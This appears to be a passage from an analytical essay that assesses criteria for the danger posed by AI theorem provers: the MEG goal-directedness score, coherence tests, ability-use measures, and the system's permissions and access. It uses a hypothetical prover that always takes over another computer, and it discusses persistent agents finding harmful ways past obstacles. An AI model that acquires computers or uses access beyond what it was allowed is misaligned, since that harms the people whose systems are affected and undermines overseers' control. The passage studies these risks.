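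A system's **MEG** score depends on which goal the observer chooses, and a high score for finding accepted proofs isn't a sign of danger. Suppose a toy prover has one opportunity to take over another computer and always does so. Its score for the goal of obtaining more computers is only 1 bit, because it had two options. It can score 9 bits for finding a harmless proof. The observer would therefore have to judge separately how bad each goal is, because MEG doesn't measure this.

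**Coherence tests** match none of the four columns well. E's choices of clauses violate a standard axiom of consistent choice, but E would be no more dangerous if its choices obeyed it. An agent with access to important files could do a lot of damage while behaving inconsistently. Everitt and colleagues' measure of how fully a system uses its abilities is more relevant, since a system that rarely gives up has more opportunities to find a harmful way past an obstacle. Nobody appears to have applied this measure to provers.

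With only four provers, even a perfect match would be weak evidence that a criterion tracks danger. Four systems can be ranked in 24 ways without ties, so a criterion unrelated to danger would still have a 1 in 24 chance of producing the right order. More capable systems also tend to be more persistent and have more tools, so a criterion that tracks only one of these traits can match the columns for the others too.

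None of the criteria directly measures a system's access to the world, which an engineer can read from a list of its permissions. If Liu and colleagues had limited Numina-Lean-Agent to Lean, its library, the language models it needs and a fixed budget, it would have had far fewer ways to cause harm, but it would have searched for proofs in much the same way and scored about the same at finding them. A prover can also gain ways to act while its scores barely change. After training on 100 examples, Goedel-Prover-V2 could call outside software almost as well as the general model it came from, but its success rate on miniF2F changed by only two percentage points.
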